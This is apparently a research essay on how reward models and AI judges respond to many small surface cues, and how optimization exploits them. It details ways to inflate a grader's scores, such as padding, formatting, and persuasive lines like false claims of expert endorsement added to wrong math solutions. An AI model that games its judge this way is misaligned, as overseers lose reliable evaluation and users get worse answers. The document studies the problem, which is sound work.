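The theory predicts small weights on whatever correlates with the labels, but the number of such correlations has to be measured. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models on a scale from 1 to 100. Several models answered each opening prompt, so the researchers could compare answers to the same request. They measured twelve features of the text and estimated how much each contributed to the rating, holding constant the other eleven, the model that wrote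 the answer and the answer's position on the screen.

| Feature | Change in rating per standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence | +1.58 |
| Caution phrases | +0.05 |
| Refusal or disclaimer language | −2.14 |

Seven of the twelve features were rough measures of qualities that a survey had asked participants about, such as relevance and coherence. The other five, which included length, formatting and refusal language, were not in the survey. A joint test of those five gave χ²(5) = 612, where about 5 would be typical if none of them mattered. Yet they explained little of the variation in ratings among answers to the same prompt. Which model wrote the answer and where it appeared on the screen accounted for 19.5% of that variation. Adding the seven survey-related features raised this to 22.6%, and adding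 the other five raised it to 25.6%.

The weights predicted preferences even less accurately when both answers came from the same model. In 17,908 such pairs from later in the conversations, their predictions matched the participant's preference 54.8% of the time. That is reliably better than chance but far below the 99.9% that 10,000 independent cues can reach. These are human ratings, not a judge's scores, but reward models learn from data of this kind.

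In the Skywork data, Wang and colleagues correlated surface features with the training weights they had calculated for 74,508 pairs, rather than with the preference labels. A negative correlation means that the correction gives less weight to pairs whose chosen answer has more of the feature, which suggests that the biased judge relied on that feature. The correlation was −0.23 for word count, −0.13 for the number of paragraphs, and between −0.05 and −0.08 for numbered lists, bullet points, headers and capitalized words. But among the 17,029 pairs in which the two answers differed by fewer than 30 words, the correlations for those last four features almost vanished. Formatting was mostly a proxy for length, so these six features were closer to a single cue.

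Length accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the weights (a correlation of −0.23). The rest could come from cues that nobody has named, combinations of cues, or noise in the estimates.

Some of Skywork's cues have little to do with human preferences. About 30% of the pairs come from a source in which an instruction-tuned model wrote the chosen answer and a base model, which has had no such tuning, wrote the rejected one. Any consistent difference between their answers therefore predicts the label. For example, the rejected answers contain stray formatting codes from chat transcripts, which a judge can learn to penalize without evaluating the rest of the answer.

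Trained judges show several of these effects at once. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, split a benchmark according to whether the better answer had more or less of a given feature. An older model with about 7 billion parameters was right 95% of the time when the better answer was longer and 78% when it was shorter. A 70-billion-parameter model had smaller gaps of 1 percentage point for length, 4 for the number of paragraphs and 7 for exclamation marks. Some of each gap may arise because the two halves contain different questions. Still, the larger model resembles the judge described in the argument, with several modest biases and no large one.

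These studies each measured between five and twelve features, some of which overlap, far fewer than a hundred separate cues. But weak cues are hard to find. If a cue is right 51% of the time, it takes about 10,000 pairs that differ on it to distinguish it from chance with reasonable confidence. A benchmark of a few hundred pairs would miss nearly all such cues, while a reward model trained on 77,000 pairs can pick them up. There is good evidence that judges respond to some weak cues. It is reasonable to infer from how training works that they respond to very many independent ones, but this hasn't been measured.

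### Are weak cues mistakes?

Many of these cues are real evidence of quality. Readers can't observe the quality of an answer directly, so they infer it from what they can see, an idea psychologists call the lens model. In the PRISM data, Chen and colleagues found that people perceived longer answers as more factual and answers with lists as more helpful. People with more to say tend to write more, so a judge that ignored length entirely would throw away information, though the longer answers in PRISM may merely have impressed readers.

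In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, a preference for longer answers helped the judge on some questions. RM-Bench includes harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The right answer is a proper reply and the wrong one is a short refusal. After the correction for style, accuracy on the easy version of these questions fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The researchers traced much of the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. When they restored the normal weight of those pairs, accuracy recovered to 83.0%.

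A judge can still give a legitimate cue too much weight. When Shinoda and colleagues subtracted a small length penalty from the 7-billion-parameter model's scores, its overall accuracy rose from 86.7% to 89.7%. The model became slightly less accurate when the better answer was longer and much more accurate when the better answer was shorter. Bharadwaj and colleagues found a similar excess in four reward models trained on Skywork. On answers rewritten to isolate one feature at a time, the models' choices correlated with the feature at +0.36 on average, compared with −0.12 for people's choices.

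Even a judge that weighs every cue correctly is exploitable. Suppose there are 100 independent cues, each present in 55% of good answers and 45% of bad ones. By Bayes' rule, a cue's presence should add ln(55/45) ≈ 0.20 to the score, and its absence should subtract the same amount. Good answers then score about +2 on average and bad ones about −2, with a standard deviation of 2 in each group. Given one good and one bad answer, this judge picks the good one 92% of the time.

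If whoever writes the answers learns what the judge rewards and puts all 100 cues into every answer, a bad answer scores +20, nine standard deviations above the average for an ordinary good one. Each cue now appears in 100% of good answers and 100% of bad ones, so the correct bonus for each cue is ln(100/100) = 0. The judge still adds 0.20 for each cue because it learned the bonus from answers that weren't written to please it. A cue is evidence only while good answers are more likely to have it than bad ones, and a writer who adds it to every answer removes that difference. Moya and colleagues similarly note that a deployed model that relies on such features can fail once they no longer predict what people prefer.

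Some cues are easier to manipulate than others. Padding is easy to add, so length quickly loses its value as a sign of quality under optimization. Coherence is harder to fake, since the easiest way to seem coherent over several paragraphs is usually to be coherent. Relevance is in between. Readers can tell whether an answer addresses their question, but Chen and colleagues measured relevance by the similarity between the answer and the prompt, which a writer could raise by repeating the question.

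Collecting fresh preferences doesn't automatically correct the outdated weights. If every new answer contains the cue, then Δᵢ is zero in every new pair, so the training loss doesn't push wᵢ up or down, and the judge can keep its old bonus for the cue indefinitely. To unlearn the bonus, the judge needs pairs in which only one answer has the cue, and these become rare once optimization has put the cue in nearly every answer.

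## How fast small sensitivities add up

Premise 3 says that an optimizer can move many features at once, each in the favoured direction, at little cost. To test it, take the judge with 100 sensitivities of 0.05 in its simplest form. Its score is the answer's quality q plus 0.05 times each of 100 surface features, all in standard deviations, and quality has no connection with the features:

score = q + 0.05 · (z₁ + z₂ + … + z₁₀₀)

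How much of the possible bonus an optimizer can collect depends on what limits its changes.

### Limits on each feature and limits on the total

If each feature can move by up to one standard deviation, the gain is the sum of the sensitivities, 100 × 0.05 = 5.0, as in the attack on pixels. The gain therefore grows in proportion to the number of features.

Now suppose each feature can move by any amount, as long as the total distance, √(d₁² + … + d₁₀₀²), is at most 1. If all 100 features have a sensitivity of 0.05, the best plan moves each one by 0.1 and gains 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5. If the sensitivities differ, the best plan moves each feature in proportion to its sensitivity and gains √(s₁² + … + sₙ²). With equal sensitivities, the gain grows with √n, so doubling it takes four times as many features.

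A still tighter limit caps the sum of the absolute changes at 1, as if every change took up part of the same limited space in the answer. Spreading the changes across features then has no advantage over putting the whole change into one feature.

| What the optimizer may do | Gain with 25 features | With 100 | With 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move each feature by up to 1 | 1.25 | 5.0 | 20 |
| Move a total distance of 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
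| Make changes that sum to 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derive all three results from one lemma. They also point out that a fair comparison must adjust the limits for the number of inputs. Moving 100 features by one standard deviation each covers a distance of 10, and an optimizer with a distance limit of 10 also gains 5.0. In practice, the important question is whether the distance limit grows with the number of features.

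The table also assumes that every sensitivity stays at 0.05, but a judge would become less accurate as it gained more biases of that size. With 100 independent features, the total bias of ordinary answers has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the judge picks the better of two random answers about 85% of the time. With 400 features, the judge would need sensitivities of 0.025 to stay that accurate, and these would sum to 10. With 10,000 features, it would need sensitivities of 0.005, which would sum to 50. An accuracy test therefore limits the sum of the squared sensitivities, but the sum of the sensitivities themselves can keep growing with √n.

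Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) found in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that adversarial examples for images become easier to construct as the number of inputs rises, across many datasets and network designs. They leave open whether the geometry of the data or the design of the networks causes this.

### Selecting the best of 64 answers

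Best-of-N selection can't change any feature, so its effect depends on how much the total bias happens to vary between drafts. If the features vary independently, their contributions to the variance add up to 100 × 0.05² = 0.25, which gives the standard deviation of 0.5.

Suppose instead that every pair of features correlates at 0.1. This is a weak correlation, with each feature accounting for 1% of the variation in any other. But there are 4,950 pairs, and all of them add to the variance:

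0.05² × (100 + 100 × 99 × 0.1) = 2.725

The standard deviation is now 1.65, more than three times as large.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, work out what best-of-N delivers when quality and bias are independent and normally distributed. The highest of 64 scores lies about 2.34 standard deviations above the average. On average, that excess splits between quality and bias in proportion to their variances, so the quality of the chosen answer is

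2.34 / √(1 + variance of bias / variance of quality)

| | Independent features | Every pair correlates at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of total bias | 0.50 | 1.65 |
| Quality of the chosen answer | 2.10 | 1.21 |
| Bias in its score | 0.52 | 3.31 |
| Average rise in each feature | 0.10 | 0.66 |
| Better of two random answers picked | 85% | 67% |

When a judge is used only to select among answers, a flawless one would choose an answer with a quality of 2.34. Many small independent biases reduce that quality by about a tenth, and they raise each feature by an amount that no reader would notice. Weakly correlated biases can reduce it by about half, and the chosen answer's score then comes far more from bias than from quality.

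A correlation of only 0.03 is enough to make the total bias vary as much as quality does. But a judge like that also makes many mistakes on ordinary answers, so a plain accuracy test should give some warning. The judge with independent biases passes that test more easily, and its biases matter mainly when an optimizer can change the features directly.

Measured correlations between the score and a single feature are similarly modest. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) had a small language model write 64 answers to each prompt, then correlated score with length within each set. On general-purpose prompts, the correlation ranged from −0.06 to +0.17 across five reward models. If scores and lengths were normally distributed, choosing the highest-scoring of 64 answers would increase length by at most 0.17 × 2.34 ≈ 0.4 standard deviations.

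In the normal model, a larger N always improves the chosen answer. With correlated biases, its quality rises from 1.21 at N = 64 to about 1.58 at N = 512. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) makes the general point that if a judge's errors are normal and independent of quality, true quality must rise whenever the score does. In practice, quality can fall. When Yu and colleagues used an older reward model to choose among answers to school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. A sum of many small normal errors can't produce such a decline, but rare answers with hugely inflated scores could, and one large flaw in the judge would be enough to inflate them.

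### Training toward the score

Reinforcement learning can shift the features, but larger shifts incur a larger drift penalty. Shifting a normally distributed feature by d standard deviations produces a KL divergence of d²/2, and the divergences add for independent features. The penalty therefore works like a limit on total distance. Raising all 100 independent features by one standard deviation produces a KL divergence of 50.

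Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a general bound of this kind. If a quantity is normally distributed with standard deviation σ among the starting model's answers, a KL divergence of K can raise its average by at most

σ · √(2K)

For the total bias, σ is 0.5, and K = 50 gives 0.5 × 10 = 5.0, the full bonus.

Best-of-64 has a KL divergence of only 3.2 by the usual formula, log N − (N − 1)/N. Reaching 50 by selection would take about 10²² drafts. A trained model can reach 50 far more easily, because the divergence accumulates over the whole answer. In a 500-token answer, a divergence of 50 is 0.1 per token, so each token is on average about 10% more probable than under the starting model. Whether developers would accept that much drift depends on the penalty they set.

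How far each feature moves follows from the form of the best possible policy under the penalty. That policy multiplies the original probability of every answer by e^(score/λ), where λ is again the strength of the penalty, and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. For a single normal feature with sensitivity s, this means multiplying e^(−z²/2) by e^(sz/λ). The product is again a bell curve of the same width, but its centre has moved from 0 to s/λ. Lamparth and colleagues give the version for many features:

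shift in the average features = Σs / λ

Here s is the list of sensitivities and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of features varies together. Each feature moves because of its own sensitivity and the sensitivities of the features that tend to vary with it.

With λ = 0.5 and independent features, each feature rises by 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and the total bonus is 0.5. Quality rises by 2, since the judge gives it a weight of 1. If every pair of features correlates at 0.1, each feature rises by 1.09 under the same penalty, because it also rises with the 99 others. The total bonus is then 5.45, while quality still rises by 2. The drift penalty therefore defends fairly well against small biases that are independent, but poorly against correlated ones.

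The formula assumes that quality can keep rising, but a model can't write much better answers just by changing its habits. Once quality stops improving, further drift can raise the score only through features. Aouad and colleagues show one reason why quality might stop improving. In their theoretical model, optimizing against a reward model trained on M comparisons can raise true quality by at most √(2 log(1 + 2pM)) standard deviations, where p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. For a dataset the size of Skywork, which has 77,000 pairs, quality reaches this ceiling at a KL divergence of at most about 12, far below the 50 needed to move 100 independent features. Their theoretical model treats each answer's quality as unrelated to every other's, so the reward model learns nothing about new answers from the ones it has seen. Real reward models do generalize, so the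 figure of 12 is only an illustration.

They also tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter reward model standing in for true quality. They trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons, then used them to choose among up to 8,192 answers. The highest true quality attainable with these smaller models grew very slowly with more data, close to √(log M), though log M fitted almost as well. Reweighting the answers by e^(score/λ) gave nearly the same pattern as best-of-N.

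Lamparth and colleagues note that doubling every score in the shift formula has the same effect as halving λ. A penalty that limits one judge's biases may therefore be too weak for another judge that ranks answers in the same order but gives scores twice as large. Σ can also shift features to which the judge has zero sensitivity. If hedging is such a feature and correlates at −0.5 with a rewarded feature, it falls half as far as the rewarded feature rises.

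An experiment in the same paper may show this kind of coupling. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model against a recent reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token. Answers averaged 170 tokens with the strongest penalty and 204 without one. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, although they had not changed the reward for confidence. They suspect that the penalty made the model drop hedges, which reward models tend to score lower anyway, but they did not test this directly. The 41% is also uncertain (the interval is 29% to 52%) because there were only four runs per setting.

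The formula is least reliable under strong optimization because it depends on averages and covariances. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) finds that under weak optimization, sycophancy grows if sycophantic answers score higher on average. Under strong optimization, the few highest-scoring answers determine the outcome, so sycophancy can move in the opposite direction from what the averages predict.

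### Using sensitivities too small to notice

An optimizer doesn't need to know that bold text is worth 0.05. It follows the total score, and the features come along.

Suppose we estimate each sensitivity from 500 scored answers. Scores vary with a standard deviation of 1.12, so every estimate has a standard error of 1.12/√500 = 0.05, as large as the sensitivity itself. Most of the 100 estimates would be statistically indistinguishable from zero, but about 84 would still have the right sign and about 16 the wrong one. Moving each feature by one standard deviation in its estimated direction would gain (84 − 16) × 0.05 = 3.4 of the possible 5.0.

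Reinforcement learning does something similar without a list of features. If high-scoring answers contain slightly more bold text, an update will on average make the model use slightly more of it. Accidental differences between high- and low-scoring answers change from batch to batch, so their effects largely cancel, while the judge's real sensitivities keep moving the model in the same direction.

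Noise in the scores slows this down. A prompted judge may give the same answer different grades on different runs. If that adds random error with a standard deviation of 2, then 500 answers reveal the right sign for only about 69 of the 100 features, and the gain drops to 1.9. Getting back to 84 correct signs takes about 2,100 answers. A training run that scores many thousands of answers can supply that many, although wrong guesses also use up some of the permitted drift.

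Best-of-N can't average out noise, because it chooses separately for each prompt. Noise therefore reduces bias under selection only by making the selection worse. The same random error would lower the chosen answer's bias from 0.52 to 0.26, but it would also lower its quality from 2.10 to 1.02.

### Signs, overlap, conflict and saturation

If the judge rewards 50 of the features and penalizes the other 50, raising all of them leaves the score unchanged, but an optimizer can still gain 5.0 by raising the first 50 and lowering the rest. Mixed signs therefore don't protect the judge as long as the features vary independently.

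The signs of the biases matter a great deal when features occur together. With every pair correlated at 0.1 and half the signs reversed, rewards and penalties largely cancel in ordinary answers. The standard deviation of the total bias is 0.47, slightly less than with no correlation. Collecting the full bonus then requires separating features that usually go together, which takes a KL divergence of about 56. If all the signs were equal, it would take only 4.6. A judge can therefore be exploited at a low KL divergence when it rewards a cluster of features that tend to appear in the same answers, all with the same sign.

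Formatting and length are a plausible cluster, but length and sycophancy are a less plausible one, at least in Lamparth and colleagues' data. They compared 14,375 answers from eight models to people who had described a conflict in which they were at fault. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a judge that favoured both length and agreement would be rewarding two features that are slightly negatively correlated.

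Overlapping biases can also be a single bias counted several times. Bold text, headers and bullet points may all measure how heavily formatted an answer looks. If the judge responds only to that overall look, each feature may add 0.05 when tested alone, but using all three together adds much less than 0.15.

Correlation between features can strengthen the combined effect or expose double counting, depending on how the sensitivities were measured. The calculations above assume that each was measured with everything else held fixed. Suppose the 0.05 came instead from comparing ordinary answers, where a rise in one feature comes with small rises in the other 99. If every pair has a correlation of 0.1, each feature's own sensitivity is only 0.05/10.9 ≈ 0.0046, and the 100 of them sum to 0.46. Adding up the raw figures would overstate the total almost elevenfold. Rewriting an answer to change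 one feature gives a better estimate of that feature's own sensitivity, provided the other features stay the same.

Features can also limit each other when they compete for space. Lamparth and colleagues point out that an answer's length limits how many exclamation marks, bullets, headers or other items it can contain. Suppose a judge favours 100 stock phrases of ten words each, and adding any one of them is worth 0.05. An answer with 100 words to spare has room for ten of them, so the gain is 0.5. In this case the tightest limit in the first table is closer to the truth than the loosest one.

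Saturation means that further increases in a feature stop raising the judge's score. If a feature is either present or absent, and half of ordinary answers already have it, putting it in all of them raises its average by one standard deviation. The rise is only 0.5 standard deviations if 80% already have it, and 3 if 10% do. A model that already formats nearly every answer therefore has little to gain from more formatting, and more to gain from cues that are still rare.

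A judge's response can also level off before a feature reaches its maximum. If each feature levels off separately after about one standard deviation, the optimizer can still gain 5.0, and spreading changes over many features becomes even more useful. But a shared ceiling would stop the sum from growing. On a ten-point scale, an answer with a grade of 8 can gain at most 2 points, however many favoured features it adds. The sum would also stop growing if confidence, formatting and length all acted on a single impression of thoroughness that levels off. Only tests of combined changes can distinguish these cases (*Whether biases add when cues are combined in real judges*).

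### The effective number of features

The length of a list of biases says little about their combined effect. A more useful figure is the effective number of features, which allows for unequal sizes and for overlap:

effective number = (|s₁| + … + |sₙ|)² / variance of the total bias

The variance is measured across ordinary answers and is written sᵀΣs in matrix notation. For 100 independent sensitivities of 0.05, the formula correctly gives 5²/0.25 = 100. If all 100 features always rose and fell together, it would give 5²/5² = 1.

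When sensitivities differ in size, the large ones dominate. For example, if ten independent features have a sensitivity of 0.2 and ninety have a sensitivity of 0.01, the sensitivities sum to 2.9 and the variance is 0.409, so the effective number of features is about 21. If the optimizer moves every feature by one standard deviation, the ninety weak ones together provide less than a third of the gain.

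Correlation between features lowers the number quickly. With 100 equal sensitivities of the same sign and a correlation of 0.1 between every pair of features, it is 25/2.725 ≈ 9.2. Extending the list to 1,000 such features raises it only to 9.9, and it can never exceed 10, however long the list. If the judge's sensitivities to positively correlated features have opposite signs, the number can exceed the length of the list, because the judge then favors combinations of features that are uncommon.

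By the bound from Aouad and colleagues, a bonus equal to the sum of the sensitivities requires a KL divergence of at least half the effective number, which is 50 for the independent features and 4.6 for the correlated ones. A low effective number therefore makes a judge easier to exploit, but it also makes the bias easier to see. In the correlated case, ordinary answers that are one standard deviation higher on any one feature score about 0.55 higher on average, because the other 99 features tend to be higher too, compared with only 0.05 higher in the independent case.

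## Whether biases add when cues are combined in real judges

Premise 1 is that a judge's responses to separate features roughly add. To test it, a researcher needs at least four versions of the same answer: the original, one with cue A, one with cue B, and one with both. If adding both cues raises the score by more than the sum of their separate effects, the cues reinforce each other, and if it raises the score by less, they weaken each other. Most studies of judge bias don't include the version with both cues.

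### Two persuasive cues in one wrong solution

The most direct test comes from Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, who asked whether persuasive wording raises the grade of a wrong answer. They took 40 problems from AMC, a mathematics competition, and up to 100 from each of five other benchmarks. GPT-4o wrote a solution to each problem with deliberate errors, and people checked that the reasoning could be followed. The researchers then added wording that left the mathematics untouched. It came in seven kinds:

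- consistency (the grader has approved similar work before)
- majority (most people agree with the solution)
- flattery of the grader
- reciprocity (the writer's effort deserves something in return)
- pity
- authority (an expert has endorsed the solution)
- identity (agreeing is part of the grader's role)

Fourteen prompted judges graded the solutions from 0 to 5. The effects of single cues were mostly small. In the main comparison of four judges on six benchmarks, reciprocity raised the average score in 23 of 24 cases and consistency in 22, but pity in only 7. Where consistency raised scores, the average rise was 3.55%, or roughly a tenth of a point. Some effects were large. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, gave average scores 52.9% higher on the AMC problems when told that an expert had endorsed the solution. Larger models weren't reliably more resistant.

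The cues also worked when a judge compared two solutions. On 100 MATH problems, adding the consistency cue to one solution raised its share of wins from 36% to 42%. The other solution's share fell only from 41% to 40.5%, so most of the new wins had been ties.

For one judge, Qwen 2.5 14B, Hwang and colleagues also tried every pair of cues. Consistency plus identity was the strongest:

| Benchmark | Consistency alone | Identity alone | Sum of the two | Both together |
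|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC | +1.7% | +1.5% | 3.2% | +7.2% |
| GSM8K | +2.2% | +2.4% | 4.6% | +7.9% |
| MATH | +1.6% | +0.7% | 2.3% | +6.3% |
| MathQA | +3.4% | +2.5% | 5.9% | +8.9% |
| MMLU | +2.6% | +0.6% | 3.2% | +5.8% |
| SVAMP | +2.6% | +1.4% | 4.0% | +10.6% |

The pair's combined effect is larger than the sum of the two cues' separate effects on all six benchmarks, and on average it is twice as large. The other published pairs give similar results. Ten pairs on six benchmarks give 60 comparisons, and the combined effect is larger than the sum in 59 of them and equal to it in the other. The combined effect averages +6.4%, compared with 3.5% for the sums.

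These ten are the strongest of 21 possible pairs, which inflates the averages. Six of the eleven missing pairs include pity, the weakest cue, and may well show less reinforcement or none. Selection alone probably doesn't explain an excess that appears so consistently across benchmarks, but nobody can tell from the published pairs how much reinforcement is typical.

The combined effect also depends little on which cues are combined. On SVAMP, the separate effects of authority and majority sum to 1.2%, but together they raise the score by 9.5%. The separate effects of reciprocity and consistency sum to 6.0%, but together they raise it by 9.0%. If the cues kept their separate strengths and reinforced each other a little, the second pair should raise the score clearly more than the first. Perhaps the judge responds to something both pairs share, such as the amount of extra text about the solution.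 Each separate effect already includes the effect of that cue's length, so length alone would explain the excess over the sums only if the second addition raised the score more than the first. A control with two neutral sentences would help to settle this, but the paper doesn't describe one.

Rounding in the grades could also make the combined effect of two cues look larger than the sum of their separate effects. The judges could use decimals, but a rise of 2% is only 0.07 points, and a judge that tends to give round numbers can't show a change that small on any one solution. The average then rises because a few solutions gain half a point or more. If many solutions are just below the threshold for a higher grade, two cues together can raise their grades when neither can alone, even if the cues' effects on the judge's underlying impression are additive.

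Finally, the direction of the bias differs between judges. The majority cue lowered GPT-4o's scores on all six benchmarks, by 2.6% to 6.5%. For Qwen 2.5 14B, adding the majority cue to the consistency cue raised the AMC score by 6.9%. For GPT-4o on AMC, the majority cue alone lowered the score by 6.4% and the consistency cue alone raised it by 3.1%, so the two together would lower it by about 3% if their effects add. Nobody has published results for pairs of cues with GPT-4o.

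### Regressions with several style variables

Statistical models fitted to many ordinary comparisons provide a second kind of evidence. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) analyzed votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two unnamed models. It added four terms to the usual Bradley-Terry model, for differences in length, lists, headers and bold text. Because the voters are people, the results apply to AI judges only indirectly, through the preference data that judges learn from.

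| Feature | Coefficient with length and formatting fitted separately | Coefficient with all four fitted together |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.267 | 0.249 |
| Lists | 0.111 | 0.031 |
| Headers | 0.044 | 0.024 |
| Bold text | 0.056 | 0.019 |
| Sum | 0.478 | 0.323 |

Once the model accounts for length, the sum of the three formatting coefficients shrinks by about two thirds. As in the Skywork data, formatting is partly a proxy for length. If two answers are otherwise equal but one is a unit higher on each of the four features, the separately estimated coefficients predict that the higher one wins 62% of the time, and the jointly estimated ones predict 58%.

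LMArena's 2025 follow-up, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended the model to ten variables by adding emoji and five grades of tone. Length still has the largest coefficient, at 0.238, and no other coefficient exceeds 0.043 in absolute value. When the model includes formatting and length, the coefficient for a very positive tone falls from 0.042 to 0.029, and that for a positive tone from 0.026 to 0.015. So tone also overlaps with formatting and length, but more than half of its apparent effect remains.

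Shrinking coefficients can look like evidence that cues weaken each other, but they only show that the features tend to occur in the same answers. To measure weakening or reinforcement, the model needs a term for the combination:

score = quality + γ₁a + γ₂b + γ₁₂ab

Here a and b are the amounts of two features in one answer. The features reinforce each other if γ₁₂ is positive and weaken each other if it is negative. The published Arena models leave this term out, so they always add the features' effects, and would do so even if voters responded to bold text only in answers without lists.

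They also assume that more of a feature always moves the score in the same direction, which is not true of tone on LMArena. Answers with a very negative tone beat those with a negative tone 65% of the time, although both lose to positive ones. If an optimizer moved tone steadily in one direction, the score would fall and then rise.

Controlling for several features at once can also reveal biases that offset each other. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) ranks models by human votes and corrects for length, formatting and loading time (its users preferred answers that took longer to load). Without corrections, Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked 5th. Correcting for length alone dropped it to 10th, while correcting for either formatting or loading time alone raised it to 3rd. With all three corrections, it ranked 8th. Its long answers had been raising its rank, while its formatting and loading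 time had been lowering it slightly, as one would expect if nobody had optimized its answers for all three features.

*Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* proposes using Bayesian generalised linear models to estimate several biases in AI judges at once. These models include combination terms only if the researcher adds them, and estimating those terms requires enough answers with both features.

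### What the benchmarks of judge bias combine

Several benchmarks cover many biases without combining them. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) normally changes one family of cues at a time. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested nine biases on 15 judges with 13,251 altered prompts, each containing one cue. Seven of the judges were ordinary prompted models, and the other eight were typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict and write no text. Some cues had large effects on their own. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical typed decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

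Lukassen and colleagues also found that most of their tests mainly flipped verdicts the judge had been unsure of. Changes in accuracy or win rate are therefore a poor test of whether biases add. Suppose each of two cues adds exactly 1 to the gap between two scores. An answer that starts with a 50% chance of winning goes to 73% with one cue and 88% with both. An answer that starts at 10% goes to 23% and then 45%. The second cue seems weaker than the first in one case and stronger in the other, although both cues change the score gap by the same amount. Typed decision models would suit a proper test because researchers can convert their probabilities back into score gaps.

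Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, do study what they call compositional bias, but they mean a judge's failure to combine the question, the image and the answer when it grades. They replaced the image with a black one, deleted the question, or did both. A good judge should then lower its score, since it can no longer check the answer. The figures below are average drops as a share of the largest possible drop, for three of the 26 judges:

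| Judge | Image removed | Question removed | Sum | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (with reasoning) | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.73 | 0.89 |

For GPT-5 mini, the effects of the two pieces of missing evidence nearly add. GPT-5.1 lowers its score no further when both are missing than when only one is, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite lowers its score by more than the sum of the separate effects. Missing evidence isn't a style cue, so these results can't be applied to bold text or a confident tone. But the differences between these judges show that a pattern found in one judge, such as the reinforcement in Qwen 2.5 14B, may not hold for others.

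Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, trained reward models on preference data with a small share of added pairs in which the chosen answer had bold text or a list and the rejected one didn't. With bold pairs making up 0.7% of the data, the model preferred the bold version of an answer 88% of the time. With list pairs at 1.4%, it preferred the list version 79.5% of the time. A model trained on both sets preferred bold 83% of the time and lists 80%, so learning one bias did little to weaken the other. Zhang and colleagues had to use more list pairs than bold pairs to get this balance, because bold text tended to dominate when the amounts were equal. The result supports premise 2, since one judge can hold several biases at nearly full strength. It provides little evidence about premise 1, because the reported win rates are for bold text and lists separately, not for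 answers with both.

### Opposing effects and repeated cues

One edit can contain several cues that work against each other. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had judges decide whether programs were correct after small changes that didn't affect what the code did. Adding one unused function had no consistent effect. The researchers suggest that the extra length made the code look better while the irrelevant content made it look less coherent, and that the two effects roughly cancelled out, but they didn't test them separately.

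They then added more unused functions to Python programs and gave them to Gemini 2.0 Flash. The judge wrongly accepted 37% of the incorrect programs with no unused functions, 43% with one, 40% with two, 50% with four, 55% with six and 53% with eight. The bias grew well beyond the effect of a single function and then apparently levelled off. Eight similar cues may behave differently from eight distinct ones, but this is one of the few experiments that test more than two changes at a time.

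In *PRISM*, which presents a method for correcting judges (unrelated to the dataset of that name), Yamamoto and Kuroki (2026) changed the judge's instructions and kept the answers the same. They told Jev, a typed decision model, to give a property such as length, formality or hedging more or less weight than usual. Jev did not respond linearly. In a linear response, "more" and "less" would shift the scores by equal amounts in opposite directions, but the part of the response that was the same for both instructions was 0.89 times as large as the part that reversed. The effects also didn't simply add when instructions for two properties were combined. Jev may have interpreted the instructions loosely, so this is weak evidence about how a judge responds to real differences between answers, but it does count against treating a prompted judge as a fixed weighted sum whose weights can be adjusted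 one at a time.

### From two cues to a hundred

No published study appears to have put dozens of surface features into the same answers and compared the change in score with the sum of the separate effects. There also seems to be no full factorial test of length, formatting and tone on an AI judge, which would need only eight versions of each answer. *JudgeProfile* (2026) comes closest in the number of features. It estimates how much 87 attributes, from humour and politeness to logical validity, matter to judges' verdicts. But these estimates don't show what happens when an answer scores high on many attributes at once.

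Experiments with pairs of cues can't show whether many biases add, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of features. A judge with 100 sensitivities of 0.05 gives a total bonus of 5.0 if the biases simply add. If each of the 4,950 pairs adds an extra 0.001, the pairs contribute another 4.95 and the total nearly doubles. In a test of two cues, the combined effect would be 0.101 instead of 0.100, and almost any experimenter would call that additive.

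If each pair instead subtracts 0.001, using all 100 features gains only 0.05, the same as using one. The gain peaks at about 1.3 with about 50 features, so the optimizer does better by stopping there. The argument from small biases would still hold, but the effect would be roughly a quarter of what was expected. A reduction this small would be just as hard to detect in a single pair.

The reinforcement in Qwen 2.5 14B is far larger than 0.001, but it has to shrink somewhere between two cues and seven. On MATH, the seven separate effects sum to 6.7%, and the ten published pairs exceed their sums by 2.3 percentage points on average. If all 21 pairs exceeded their sums by that much, a solution with all seven cues would score about 5.5 on a scale that ends at 5. The judge might even penalize a solution that appeals to it in seven different ways.

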